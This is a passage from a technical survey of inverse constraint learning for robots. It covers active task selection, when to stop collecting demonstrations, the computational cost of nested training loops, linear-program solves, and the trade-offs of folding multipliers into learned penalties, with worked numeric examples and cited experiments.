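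Kim and colleagues also write that one could easily extend the analysis from a finite list of candidates to an infinite class. The usual way is to cover the class with a fine grid and argue that neighbouring constraints behave alike. This works for the constraint that scores a policy, because the payoff is linear in it, but less easily for the constraint that produces the policy. With a budget of 0, raising the cost of a route from 0 to 0.01 can change the policy completely.

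### When the learner can choose its tasks

Choosing tasks can be much more efficient than drawing them at random. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers an agent that serves the same person on many tasks. Each task has its own known reward R, and the person maximises R + θ*, where θ* gives each state an unknown value between −1 and 1 that is the same on every task. The results are only a guide for ICL, because θ* is a fixed penalty or bonus, whereas a constraint in ICL has a separate multiplier for each task.

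If the agent may design its tasks freely, it can use an environment where the person in any state can either stay forever or leave for a reference state worth 0. The person stays in state s only if θ*(s) + R(s) is at least 0. By setting R(s), the agent asks a yes-or-no question about every state at once, and each answer halves the range of possible values for θ*(s). Four demonstrations determine θ* to within 0.1, however many states there are. If the constraint is an outright ban, one demonstration with a reward for staying in every state would be enough.

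Real users can rarely build such an environment. Amin and colleagues therefore also study tasks that arrive in any order, even one designed to mislead the agent. The agent proposes a policy for each task, and the person gives a demonstration only if the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε. The agent's method works as follows:

1. Keep an ellipsoid that contains every θ still considered possible.
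2. Act as if the centre of the ellipsoid were the true θ.
3. After a mistake, compare the person's occupancy measure with the agent's. The person's policy is better under the true θ, which rules out at least half of the ellipsoid.
4. Enclose the remaining part in the smallest possible ellipsoid, and continue.

For d unknown values, the agent makes at most 2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d/ε) mistakes, or about 121,000 when d = 100 and ε = 0.1. Amin and colleagues also prove that any algorithm makes at least on the order of d · ln(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case. These bounds differ from the four demonstrations above because of who chooses the tasks. MT-ICL does not require choosing tasks or having a person review the agent's policies, which Kim and colleagues consider an advantage over Amin and colleagues' method.

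A single demonstration from the usual start may never reach the state where the agent made its mistake, so Amin and colleagues have the person take over from that state.

They also analyse a case closer to MT-ICL, where the environment is fixed and the agent can choose only the rewards. The error then depends on how much the occupancy measures of the available policies vary in the direction where they vary least. For example, if every route through a kitchen crosses the doormat and the hall equally often, no choice of rewards can separate their costs.

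### Choosing start and goal states

The method in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, called GP-ACL, chooses tasks for a robot that takes the shortest safe path between two points. It looks for places where the unknown constraint bends the path, since those places must lie on the boundary of an obstacle. Each round has four steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to the boundary points found so far. This model predicts the constraint's value at every point and how uncertain that prediction is.
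2. Draw several plausible constraints from the model, and find the most uncertain point on the boundary of each.
3. Place a start and a goal near that point so that the shortest safe path between them should press against the boundary there.
4. Collect the demonstrations and add their boundary points to the data.

In step 3, where to place the start and goal depends on the shape of the obstacle. If the obstacle bulges outwards, they should lie on either side of the bulge. If its boundary curves inwards, they should lie along the line perpendicular to the boundary. The shape isn't known in advance, so the method generates one start-goal pair of each kind.

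The experiments compare the method with random choices of start and goal. The table shows the share of test points that each misclassified as safe or unsafe:

| Robot and constraint | GP-ACL | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first constraint | 0.04% | 2.12% |
| Unicycle, second constraint | 0.00% | 0.88% |
| Unicycle, third constraint | 0.44% | 5.08% |
| Quadcopter, hourglass-shaped obstacle | 0.81% | 5.77% |
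| Point robot in a plane, rectangular obstacle | 2.38% | 3.08% |

Most of the improvement is near the boundaries of obstacles, where mistakes are most likely to affect a robot that takes shortest paths. The gain on the rectangular obstacle is small. The paper's conclusion also mentions a substantially smaller set of demonstrations, but the reported figures compare accuracy, so they don't show how many fewer demonstrations chosen tasks would need to reach the same accuracy.

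### Which tasks inform most

A task is informative if the constraints still in contention predict different behaviour from its expert. For MT-ICL, a practical way to find such a task is to choose a reward that leads into or through areas that the current constraint forbids but no expert has visited. An expert who enters these areas shows that the ban was wrong, while one who gives up reward to avoid them supports it. Ideally, the reward ranks several doubtful options above those already known to be safe, because the expert's choice then also tests every option ranked above it.

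Two tasks with almost the same reward fail this test, because every remaining constraint predicts almost the same behaviour on both, so the second demonstration rules out little. Amin and colleagues note that this is harmless if future tasks are also similar, because the agent already knows how to behave on them. It becomes a problem when a later task is different.

Near-duplicate tasks can also lead the game to forbid safe behavior. Suppose that, in the four-route example, a user collects three copies of task 1 and one each of tasks 2 and 3, and the learner explores as before. The learner's exploratory visits to C and D on the copies outnumber the experts' visits to them on the other tasks. An ideal regression then gives both safe routes a small positive cost, and only the filter stops the game from forbidding them. Since a trained network applies the filter only approximately, it is safer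 to give a group of near-duplicates the weight of a single task. The formula for K also assumes independent tasks, so two thousand small variations on ten tasks count for little more than ten tasks.

A yes-or-no test of independence does not detect this problem. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a rank condition under which two experts in environments with different dynamics determine a reward up to a constant. In one example, the agent's actions have almost no effect on where it goes. The condition holds as long as the effect is nonzero, but a reward that makes both experts nearly optimal can perform very poorly in a new environment. The differences between tasks have to be large enough to detect despite noise in the demonstrations and solver errors.

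### Deciding when to stop

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rule for when to stop collecting demonstrations. The user chooses a confidence level, such as 90%, and a reward that the final policy should reach. The method learns a constraint meant to be at least as strict as the true one with that confidence. With few demonstrations, the constraint has to be very strict, so the policy earns little reward. If it earns less than the target, the user collects more demonstrations, which allow a looser constraint at the same confidence.

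The rule is useful because it connects the amount of data to the reward the robot loses through caution. However, the confidence estimate comes from a neural network, so users should check it against demonstrations left out of the network's training. The network also adds up evidence from each trajectory separately, so many near-identical trajectories might raise the confidence even if they add no new information.

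Tasks chosen because they are informative make poor test data, because they are not random draws from the tasks the robot will face. A user can choose the training tasks deliberately and set aside a random sample for testing. If 29 randomly drawn experts all satisfy the learned constraint, the user can be 95% confident that it would rule out the behaviour of at most 10% of experts on future tasks. This test detects only constraints that forbid too much, so someone who knows the true rule has to watch the robot act under the learned constraint to find out whether it forbids too little.

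## Counting what each round costs

Every task added to the game also adds a policy to train in every round. A run consists of nested loops. Each of the N rounds solves K constrained problems, one per task. Solving one of them with the multiplier loop takes M updates of λ, and each update needs a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) on the reward r − λc. At the end of the round, the constraint player refits c once. This gives

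total cost = N × (K × M × C_RL + C_c),

where C_RL is the cost of one RL solve and C_c is the cost of one constraint update. Ten rounds, ten tasks and 20 multiplier updates take 2,000 RL solves but only ten constraint updates.

The factor M comes from using an ordinary RL solver on a constrained problem. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) shows that averaging the optimal policies from a particular sequence of unconstrained problems gives an optimal constrained policy. An ordinary solver can therefore handle the constrained problem, but it has to run many times.

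### What can run in parallel

Within a round, the K tasks share the constraint and nothing else, so K machines can solve them at the same time. The other two loops are sequential. A new round can't start until the constraint player has seen the policies from the last one, and a new λ depends on the cost of the policy trained under the old λ. With one machine per task, a run takes at least

N × (M × t_RL + t_c),

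where t_RL is the time of an RL solve on the slowest task and t_c is the time of a constraint update. In the example above, this means waiting for 200 solves instead of 2,000. Further machines can help only within a solve, for example by running several copies of the simulator to collect experience faster.

The regret bound gives N of order 1/ε² for an error of ε per time step. The theoretical values of M can be much larger. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) analyses a multiplier loop whose policy must come within ε of the best average reward per step without breaking the constraint. The loop uses on the order of 1/(ε²ζ⁴) updates, where the slack ζ is the margin by which the safest policy meets the constraint. With the constants included, this is up to about 6.7 billion updates for ε = 0.1 and ζ = 0.5.

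That many updates are enough for the proof, but practical implementations use far fewer. They usually adjust λ while training a single policy, so M × C_RL becomes the time taken by one longer training run. The formula still shows what the time is spent on, but M is no longer a separate number that users can read from the settings.

### Small environments with known dynamics

If the environment has few states and the user knows its transition probabilities, a linear program can replace the multiplier loop. A linear program maximises a linear function of some variables, subject to linear equations and inequalities. Here, the variables are q_t(s, a), the probability that the robot is in state s and takes action a at time step t. Adding them up over t gives the occupancy measure. The program is to

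maximise the sum over t, s, a of q_t(s, a) · r(s, a),

subject to four conditions:

- *Start:* for every state s, the sum over a of q₁(s, a) is the probability of starting in s.
- *Flow:* for every state s′ and every step t before the last, the sum over a of q_{t+1}(s′, a) equals the sum over s, a of P(s′ | s, a) · q_t(s, a).
- *Budget:* the sum over t, s, a of q_t(s, a) · c(s, a) is at most b.
- *Sign:* no q_t(s, a) is negative.

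The flow equations ensure that the robot acts in a state exactly as often as it arrives there. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) recovers the policy by dividing q_t(s, a) by its sum over all actions in state s at step t.

The program has T|S||A| variables, T|S| equations, one budget inequality and the sign conditions. For a 10-by-10 grid with four actions and 50 time steps, that is 20,000 variables and 5,000 equations. If the episode never ends and later steps are discounted, the time index disappears, as in *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024). The same grid then needs 400 variables and 100 equations.

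Without a budget, a simpler method called backward induction finds the best policy by starting at the last time step and working back, choosing the best action in each state. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, point out that this can fail with a budget, because the principle behind it may no longer hold. If a robot may break 0.1 plates per session on average, whether it should carry a stack of plates depends on the risks it takes in other states. The best policy may also need to choose some actions at random.

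In the four-route example with a budget of 0.5, if A has a cost of 1, the linear program for task 1 maximises 1.0q_A + 0.8q_B + 0.5q_C + 0.2q_D, where the four probabilities add up to 1 and q_A is at most 0.5. The solution takes A and B half the time each, for an average reward of 0.9. The multiplier loop only approached this mixture by alternating between the two routes, whereas the linear program finds it in one solve. It also gives the correct multiplier, 0.2, which is the extra reward per unit of extra budget.

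The problem is easier still when the budget is 0 and costs are non-negative, as in the multi-task game. The robot must then avoid every action with a positive cost and every state from which it might be forced to take one. One backward pass can remove these actions and states, and a second can find the best policy using those that remain, so no linear program or multiplier is needed. On the 50-step grid, each pass takes at most about two million multiplications.

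The linear program is also tractable in theory. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts) explains that the older ellipsoid method solves any linear program in time polynomial in its size and in the number of bits needed to write down its data. The size here is polynomial in |S|, |A| and T, so the constrained solve is polynomial too. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming on 24 November 2026. Such an algorithm bounds the number of arithmetic operations by a polynomial in |S|, |A| and T alone, however many digits the rewards, costs and probabilities have.

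Exact solves are practical only when |S| is small, as it is for grids and other coarse descriptions of an environment. The full state of a walking robot has too many values to list. Dividing each of the simulated ant's 30 state dimensions into only ten intervals would give 10³⁰ states.

### Small environments the learner must explore

If the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, it also has to spend time finding out where its actions lead. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, give a polynomial bound on the number of episodes this takes. To come within ε of the best reward while exceeding the budget by at most ε, a learner needs on the order of

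|S||A|T³/ε²

episodes, ignoring logarithms. This matches the lower bound for learning without a constraint, so the constraint adds essentially nothing to the worst-case number of episodes if small violations are acceptable.

For 100 grid cells, four actions, 20 time steps and ε = 2, the formula gives 800,000 episodes, or 16 million steps. Rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, so an error of 2 is a tenth of the maximum total of 20. The true number of episodes also depends on constants and logarithms that the formula leaves out.

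Requiring a final policy with no violation raises the bound to |S||A|T⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ is the budget minus the cost of the safest policy. In the same example with ζ = 2, that is 100 times as many episodes. The bound becomes infinite when ζ is 0. This is always the case in the multi-task game if costs are non-negative, because the budget is 0 and no policy can cost less than that. A user who wants a finite bound in that game therefore has to accept a small violation.

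The method behind these bounds estimates the transition probabilities from experience and runs the multiplier loop inside the estimated model. M therefore multiplies the computing time but not the time spent in the environment. With a solver like PPO, which learns directly from new trajectories, additional policy training takes more of both.

The multiplier loop can also give weaker guarantees while the robot is still learning. Efroni and colleagues compare learners that solve a linear program before each episode with learners that update a multiplier. The multiplier versions need less computation, but their bound covers only the net violation, so cautious episodes can cancel out unsafe ones. The linear-program versions bound the sum of the violations without cancellation. Individual policies may therefore have been unsafe even if the average net violation during multiplier training was low.

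### When exploration takes exponential time

In a large environment, solving even one RL problem can be impractical. Swamy and colleagues (2023) prove that standard inverse reinforcement learning can need on the order of |A|^T interactions with the environment to learn a policy whose reward falls short of the expert's by at most half the maximum possible reward.

Their example is a tree in which each action leads to a different branch. After T steps, the learner reaches one of |A|^T leaves, and only one leaf gives any reward. Nothing along the way shows which leaf that is, so in the worst case the learner has to visit them all. With four actions, there are about 10¹² leaves after 20 steps and about 10¹⁸ after 30. At a million steps per second, a simulator would need more than 36,000 years to take one step for each of those 10¹⁸ leaves.

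The lower bound also applies to a constrained solver that starts from scratch in an unknown environment. If the proposed constraint is zero everywhere, as in round 1 of the four-route game, the constrained problem is an ordinary RL problem. An ICL learner knows the task's reward function, but this doesn't help if it has to discover which sequence of actions leads to the rewarded leaf.

The tree example doesn't contradict the polynomial bounds for small environments, because the tree has exponentially many states. On a 100-cell grid, the polynomial bound applies even if the episodes are long. No such bound holds in the worst case for a robot with a continuous state, but many practical rewards are much easier to find than one leaf in a tree. The ant, for example, earns reward for any forward progress, so it can improve gradually.

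The constraint game doesn't necessarily require this much computation in every round either. In the inverse-RL example, the opponent can move the reward to a different leaf each round, and the solver starts a new search. In ICL, the task's reward stays the same and only the constraint changes. A learner that kept a map of the tree from round 1 could use it in round 2, but a learner that discards its experience after each round has to search again.

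The lower bound also assumes that the policy solver ignores the demonstrations. The game's guarantee only requires the learner to match the expert. In the tree, the expert's path leads straight to the reward, so a learner that starts from the demonstrations can match the expert without searching the rest of the tree.

Staying near the expert's path may not be enough to discover the constraint, though. Suppose the expert's leaf gives a reward of 0.5 and a forbidden leaf elsewhere gives 1. The learner never finds the forbidden leaf, so the constraint player gets no evidence against it. The learner is safe on this task, but a later task may lead it to that leaf, and the learned constraint would not stop it. Without a hint about where such a leaf is, the learner would have to search the tree after all.

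### The constraint update

The constraint update takes little computation if the candidate constraints form a simple convex class. For example, the FTRL update in the four-route game only rescales and clips one running total per route. On a 10-by-10 grid with four actions, the same update processes 400 numbers.

In the multi-task game with non-negative costs, keeping every expert within budget only requires setting some costs to 0. Other convex classes may require solving a convex optimisation problem, which standard solvers can handle. With a neural network, training doesn't guarantee finding the best constraint in the class, however long it runs.

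In Kim and colleagues' experiments, one constraint update evaluates about a million states (250 batches of 4,096). In the same round, the policy solver takes 200,000 environment steps on the velocity task and a million on the position task. These counts are similar, but each environment step requires a physics simulation and a decision by the policy, while the constraint update reuses recorded states and fits a linear function on these tasks.

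The gap widens with more tasks. With 200 tasks like the position task, training the policies takes 200 million environment steps per round, while the constraint update can stay at a million evaluations. But each task then supplies only about 5,000 of the states in an update, which may leave the constraint poorly fitted on some tasks. Even an update 20 times as large would process only a tenth as many states as the policy solves.

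### Step counts for the ant

The totals below show how much simulated experience Kim and colleagues' single-task runs needed. They come from calculations using the published hyperparameters, which divide training into epochs of 20,000 environment steps. The paper does not report these totals itself.

| | Velocity | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 20 | 10 |
| Epochs per round | 10 | 50 |
| Steps per epoch | 20,000 | 20,000 |
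| Total for ICL | 4 million | 10 million |
| Epochs to train once with the true constraint | 50 | 100 |
| Total with the true constraint | 1 million | 2 million |

Learning the constraint therefore takes four times as many steps on the velocity task, and five times as many on the position task, as training one policy with a known constraint. These ratios are much lower than the number of rounds because each round trains its policy for only a fifth or half as long. If every round used the full training time, both tasks would need 20 million steps.

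The warm start from behaviour cloning may allow shorter solves, but a policy that stops training too early may still earn less reward than the expert. Kim and colleagues list the constrained inner loop as a limitation because it can take more computation than ordinary RL.

The multiplier updates aren't a separate factor in the table because λ changes during policy training. But they rely on estimates of the policy's cost, which also require experience. An epoch of 20,000 steps contains about 20 full-length episodes of 1,000 steps. If the standard deviation of cost across episodes were 50 (an invented figure), the average over 20 episodes would have a 95% margin of error of about 22. Reducing the margin to 10 would take about 96 episodes, or nearly five epochs. With fewer episodes, λ partly responds to noise in the estimate.

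The totals are for a single run. Repeating each experiment with three random seeds, as in the paper, brings them to 12 million and 30 million steps. Training the simulated experts adds one or two million steps per expert, though a user with human demonstrations would not need to train them. Tuning the gains and the training length could easily take more steps than the final run.

### Ten tasks and two hundred

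In the ten-task maze experiment, each added task required only another route calculation by the grid planner, not another walking policy, so the experiment doesn't show how much computation ten full policy solves would take.

For tasks that need full training, multiplying the single-task budgets by K gives a rough estimate. The last column of the table assumes a machine that simulates and trains at 1,000 steps per second, an illustrative speed that does not come from the experiments.

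| Tasks | Steps, if each is like velocity | Steps, if each is like position | Time for position on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 million | 100 million | 28 hours |
| 200 | 800 million | 2 billion | 23 days |
| 2,120 | 8.5 billion | 21 billion | 245 days |

The last row uses the number of random tasks that the safety bound requires for 1,000 candidate constraints and an error of 0.1. With one machine per task, every row would take just under three hours, plus the constraint updates and the time waiting for the slowest task, but the total computation would be the same. More rounds would lengthen the run even with unlimited machines.

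Qadri and colleagues reached such a limit with a much simpler robot, whose state is only its position and heading. They capped the number of tasks at about 200 because the inner loop trained a full RL model for each one, and they attribute errors in the learned constraint to the resulting gaps in the demonstrations. Five rounds with 200 tasks require about 1,000 policy trainings, not counting the experts'. They trained all their models on a single graphics processor, and the training required a lot of computation even though they used a fixed penalty for violations instead of a multiplier loop.

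For tasks like the ant's, a user can estimate the total computing time before collecting all the demonstrations by timing one policy solve and multiplying by N × K. If that is too long, using fewer tasks saves computation but weakens the evidence about the constraint. Shortening each solve keeps all the tasks, but works only if the policies still match their experts' reward.

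## Making the rounds cheaper: dropping the multiplier loop and reusing the demonstrations

In the game of Kim and colleagues, the multiplier loop can increase the computation in a round by a factor of up to M. A round takes less computation if the constraint player also sets the size of the penalty, which removes the need for a multiplier, or if the policy solver uses the expert's demonstrations instead of searching for reward from scratch.

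### Folding the multiplier into the constraint

The policy player trains on r − λc, so c and λ affect the policy only through their product. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the constraint player choose the product directly. The game becomes

max over c, min over π of: J(π_E, r − c) − J(π, r − c),

and the inner problem is ordinary RL with the reward r − c.

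Their Theorem 4.1 shows that this game has the same value as the original if the class of constraints is a convex cone, meaning a convex set that contains every non-negative multiple of each of its members. The set of all non-negative cost functions meets this condition, but the set of cost functions with values between 0 and 1 does not, because doubling a cost of 0.8 gives 1.6.

The two games have the same value. The constraint player can do at least as well in the original game as in the folded one by setting λ to 1. It can do no better, because for any c and λ in the original game, the cone also contains λc, which has the same effect in the folded game.

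A second part of the theorem assumes that rewards and costs are weighted sums of the same features, with weights of either sign, and shows that the problem is then a case of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Under this assumption, the class of costs contains −c whenever it contains c, so the learner must match the expert exactly on every feature. It therefore earns the same reward as the expert and cannot be safer. A user who wants a learner that can improve on the expert should rely only on the first part, with non-negative costs.

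Task 1 of the four-route example shows what the constraint player has to do without a multiplier. Suppose a strong regulariser lets the cost of A rise by only 0.08 for each forbidden trip:

| Round | Cost of A | Reward of A minus cost | Learner takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | A |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.92 | A |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.84 | A |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.76 | B |

With a multiplier and a budget of 0, the learner would switch to B in round 2, because any positive cost rules out A. In the folded game, the learner switches only once the cost exceeds 0.2, which is A's reward advantage over B. Folding therefore removes the M updates within each round but can add rounds. The saving is also smaller than M in implementations that adjust λ while training a single policy.

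### A guarantee for a class with a cap

A cone is unbounded and therefore not compact, so the regret bound behind the 1/ε² rule for the number of rounds does not apply. Hugessen and colleagues acknowledge this but note that neural network methods often lack such a bound anyway.

For simpler classes, a cap on the costs restores a bound. Suppose the expert is optimal, and let λ* be the multiplier for which the expert's policy maximises J(π, r − λ*c*). Let the class contain every non-negative cost function up to a cap B, where B is greater than λ* and c* is at most 1. The argument has three steps:

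1. The learner's policy πᵢ is the best response to cᵢ, so its extra cost under cᵢ, compared with the expert's, is at most its extra reward.
2. By the definition of regret, the learner's average extra cost under any c in the class is therefore at most ε̄T plus its average extra reward. Setting c = 0 shows that the learner's average reward is at most ε̄T below the expert's.
3. Setting c = Bc* shows that B times the true excess cost is at most ε̄T plus the extra reward. Since the expert is optimal for r − λ*c*, the extra reward is at most λ* times the excess cost.

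The average excess cost is therefore at most ε̄T/(B − λ*). The textbook bound on ε̄ grows in proportion to B, so setting B = 2λ* makes the bound on excess cost twice that of the original game with costs between 0 and 1. The user needs a rough idea of λ* because a cap B below λ* gives no guarantee. The folded game also allows a small loss of reward, while the original guarantees at least the expert's reward in every round.

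### Tests on five simulated robots

Hugessen and colleagues tested the folded game in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on an ant, a half-cheetah, a walker, a swimmer and an inverted pendulum. Most of the constraints forbid part of the x-axis. They trained each version for 5 million steps with each of five random seeds, and measured the reward earned before the first violation and the share of episodes with a violation. Their main baseline was an existing implementation of Anwar and colleagues' multiplier method, not Kim and colleagues' game.

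The basic version rescales the rewards and clips the learned cost to between 0 and 20. Clipping technically breaks the cone condition, but rescaling should keep the necessary costs within that range. An improved version makes three changes:

- it replaces clipping with a penalty on the squared cost of the expert's states, so costs can grow freely everywhere else;
- it uses separate networks (critics) to predict future reward and future cost, since the reward stays the same while the cost keeps changing;
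- it periodically resets the last layer of the cost critic, so that early training has less lasting influence.

The basic and improved versions each had a significantly lower violation rate than the baseline on three of four summary statistics. The improved version also earned significantly more reward on all four. Most of the improvement over the basic version came from the penalty on expert states. Separate critics and resets gave a small benefit together but none individually.

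Another test used half-cheetah demonstrations of which 20%, 50% or 80% contained violations. Both the improved version and the baseline had almost no violations. The improved version earned more reward in all three cases, but the difference was significant only at 20%. An older IRL baseline earned no reward before its first violation in any of the three cases.

These results show that a multiplier is not necessary for good performance on one task, but they do not isolate the effect of removing it, because the algorithms also differed. The folded versions used soft actor-critic (SAC), an RL algorithm that reuses stored experience, while the baseline used PPO. Hugessen and colleagues also ran the baseline with SAC, but none of the six combinations of learning rates they tried worked consistently. Results varied widely between seeds, and on two of the five robots, every version's confidence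 interval for reward overlapped the baseline's. The researchers conclude only that IRL can be competitive.

The more certain benefit is simplicity. Hugessen and colleagues tuned only the constraint's learning rate, choosing between two values for each robot, whereas a PID multiplier has three gains to tune.

### Does a folded constraint carry over to a new task?

The folded game learns a penalty scaled to the old task. In their survey, Liu and colleagues object that recovering c from the combined reward r − λ*c requires λ*, and that finding λ* amounts to solving the original constrained problem. They doubt that this approach would be simpler than learning a constraint directly, but they call it a worthwhile research direction.

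However, a user often doesn't need λ*. Since r is known, subtracting it from the combined reward leaves λ*c, up to sign. Using λ*c as the constraint forbids the same behaviour as using c if the budget is also multiplied by λ*. A budget of 0 stays 0, and otherwise the expert's cost under the learned function gives the scaled budget. Hugessen and colleagues therefore recommend treating the learned function as a constraint on the new task and finding a new multiplier there. This requires one constrained solve per new task, but none while learning the constraint.

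*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches in theory and in experiments. Yue and colleagues call the folded penalty a reward correction. In their bounds, learning an explicit constraint takes 1/(1 − γ)² times as many samples, where γ is the discount factor. That is about 11 times as many for γ = 0.7 and 10,000 times as many for γ = 0.99. The extra samples are used to estimate whether each action the expert avoids would have earned more reward, which is hard if the difference is small.

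The comparison covers only upper bounds, so the true difference may be smaller. Accuracy also refers to a penalty in one bound and to a cost in the other. Both bounds assume that the learner can query any state and action for a next state and an expert action, which a user with only recorded demonstrations can't do.

Their example of a failed transfer is a grid with two columns and a forbidden cell on the direct route to the goal. The goal is worth 10, and rewards shrink by a factor of 0.7 per step. At the fork, the values of the two routes are:

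| Goal reward | Penalty | Direct route | Safe detour | Learner takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 4.9 | 2.4 | Direct route |
| 10 | 3 | 1.9 | 2.4 | Detour |
| 20 | 3 | 6.8 | 4.8 | Direct route |
| 20 | 6 | 3.8 | 4.8 | Detour |

A penalty of 3 explains the expert's detour but is too small to keep the learner safe once the goal is worth 20. The original example also makes some moves random, but doubling the reward causes the failure on its own. The last row applies the reply of Hugessen and colleagues. Rescaling the penalty for the new task makes the learner safe again.

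Yue and colleagues found the same kind of failure in experiments. On four 7-by-7 grids, the folded method learned faster in the original environment, but its penalties led to unsafe policies when the goal reward rose from 1 to between 2 and 15. Policies trained with explicit constraints stayed safe. On one grid with a small positive budget, a penalty learned with a goal reward of 1 still worked at 1.4 but failed at 1.6. On a half-cheetah robot, the learned penalty failed when the reward was raised by 10% and noise was added to the robot's observations.

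In these tests, they appear to have added the old penalty to the new reward without rescaling it. The experiments are therefore good evidence against reusing a penalty at its old size, but little evidence on whether the folded game finds the wrong places to penalise. Hugessen and colleagues report no transfer experiments.

Rescaling doesn't help when a reward correction explains the expert's behaviour with a bonus for staying on the demonstrated path, because a larger multiplier only increases that bonus. It therefore works best if the learned function is non-negative. Rescaling also enlarges errors. A penalty of 0.01 on a harmless cell has little effect at its original size, but with a budget of 0 it prohibits the agent from entering the cell.

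An explicit constraint can also fail if the budget is positive and the dynamics change. In a simplified version of another example by Yue and colleagues, entering a cell has a true cost of 1, the learned cost is 0.85, and the budget is 0.8. Both costs rule out a route that always enters the cell. In a new environment, the route enters the cell only 90% of the time, so its expected cost is 0.9 under the true constraint but 0.765 under the learned one. A planner using the learned constraint accepts the route, although its true expected cost is still over budget.

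### Why several tasks may need several multipliers

Lindner and colleagues showed earlier, in their Proposition 2, that one penalty shared by two tasks can fail even when the rewards are known. Their example has two limits, but folding can fail with only one limit.

Suppose an agent chooses between a risky action with a cost of 1 and a safe action with a cost of 0, and the budget is 0.5. The risky action earns 1 more than the safe one on the first task and 2 more on the second. Both experts use their full budget by taking the risky action half the time. A mixed policy is optimal only if the penalty cancels the advantage exactly, which requires a penalty of 1 on the first task and 2 on the second. With a shared penalty, the learner behaves as follows:

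| Shared penalty | Risky on task 1 | Risky on task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Between 1 and 2 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Above 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| *Experts* | *50%* | *50%* | *50%* |

In the second row, the learner incurs twice the permitted cost on task 2 and gives up reward on task 1. But its average matches the experts', so the constraint player gains nothing by changing the penalty. An entropy bonus reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With a weight of 1 and a penalty of 1.5, the learner takes the risky action 38% of the time on task 1 and 62% on task 2.

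This happens because a folded multi-task game limits only the sum of excess costs across all tasks, as Yang and Sibai's pooled condition does.

Even on one task, a penalty alone may not guarantee a safe policy. With a penalty of exactly 1 on the first task, the two actions tie, so an ordinary solver may return a policy that always takes the risky one. Lindner and colleagues prove that in some constrained problems, every reward an IRL algorithm could infer has an unsafe optimal policy (Proposition 1). The original game avoids this problem by returning a mixture of policies or by using a solver that can enforce the budget directly.

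With a budget of 0, the conflict disappears. Both experts always take the safe action, and any penalty above 2 makes the learner do the same on both tasks. If costs are non-negative and the experts' cost is 0, excess costs are never negative, so they cannot cancel out either. The ant maze fits this case because its experts walk around the walls.

The shared penalty has to be large enough to deter unsafe behavior in the task where it is most tempting. If a shortcut earns 10 more reward and has a 1% chance of breaking a plate, a penalty applied only when a plate breaks must exceed 1,000 to deter the shortcut. Penalties this large can make training unstable, and the next task may need an even larger one.

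One multiplier per task is therefore necessary if the budget is positive, the limit keeps experts from earning more reward on at least two tasks, and an extra unit of cost would add different amounts of reward on those tasks. An outright ban can also require separate multipliers if the experts occasionally break it and the user sets the budget to their observed cost. If every expert obeys the ban, one sufficiently large penalty is enough for training.

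### Starting the learner in the expert's states

Removing the multiplier leaves an ordinary RL problem, which can still take exponentially many interactions if the reward is hard to find. Swamy and colleagues reduce the search for reward by starting the learner in states from the demonstrations. They developed the technique for imitation learning with an unknown reward and give three versions of it.

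*Moment matching by dynamic programming* (MMDP) trains a separate policy for each time step, working backwards from the last. At step t, the learner starts in a state the expert visited at that step, tries a random action, and then follows the policies it has already trained for the later steps. It therefore only has to learn one decision at a time. Each step needs at most on the order of

log(|Π||F|/δ) · T³|A|²/ε²

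interactions, where |Π| and |F| are the numbers of candidate policies and reward functions, ε is the permitted error, and δ is the probability of failure.

For four actions, 30 steps and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 1.3 billion interactions over all steps, leaving out constants and the logarithm. A simulator running a million steps per second would take about 22 minutes, whereas trying every leaf of the tree in the earlier example would take more than 36,000 years. The class of policies still cannot be arbitrarily large, because the logarithm grows with its size.

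*No-regret moment matching* (NRMM) trains a single policy for all time steps. It picks a random time, starts the learner in an expert state from that time, tries a random action and follows the previous policy to the end. It then improves the policy using the data from all rounds so far. The bound per round is the same.

The disadvantage of both methods is that errors can grow quadratically with the number of steps, as in the cliff example. If the average error per step is ε̄, the final policy can fall short of the expert by up to ε̄T² over T steps, and Swamy and colleagues prove that a gap this large can occur. With an average error of 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the bound is 1,000, compared with 1 if errors grew linearly.

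Behaviour cloning has the same worst case, but resets can do better because the learner sees the consequences of its actions. Suppose an expert walks along the middle of three rows, the bottom row is bad, and the learner's policy for the second step sometimes slips down a row. Behaviour cloning copies the expert and goes straight on the first step, while MMDP learns to move up first so that a later slip does no harm.

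*FILTER* starts each episode in an expert state with probability α, and otherwise starts it as usual. Its error bound is the smaller of the quadratic error from expert starts and the linear error from ordinary ones. In tests with 25 demonstrations per task, FILTER learned faster than a strong IRL baseline in four of five environments. Starting half the episodes in expert states worked best for walking robots, while starting all of them there worked best in ant mazes, where exploration is harder.

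These resets are easiest to combine with the folded game, since r − c is an ordinary reward. With a multiplier and a positive budget, the solver also has to measure the cost of full episodes from the usual start, because an episode that begins halfway through misses the earlier costs. The constraint player needs full episodes too, because the reset states would otherwise make the learner look more like the expert than it is. Swamy and colleagues collect separate full trajectories for this purpose.

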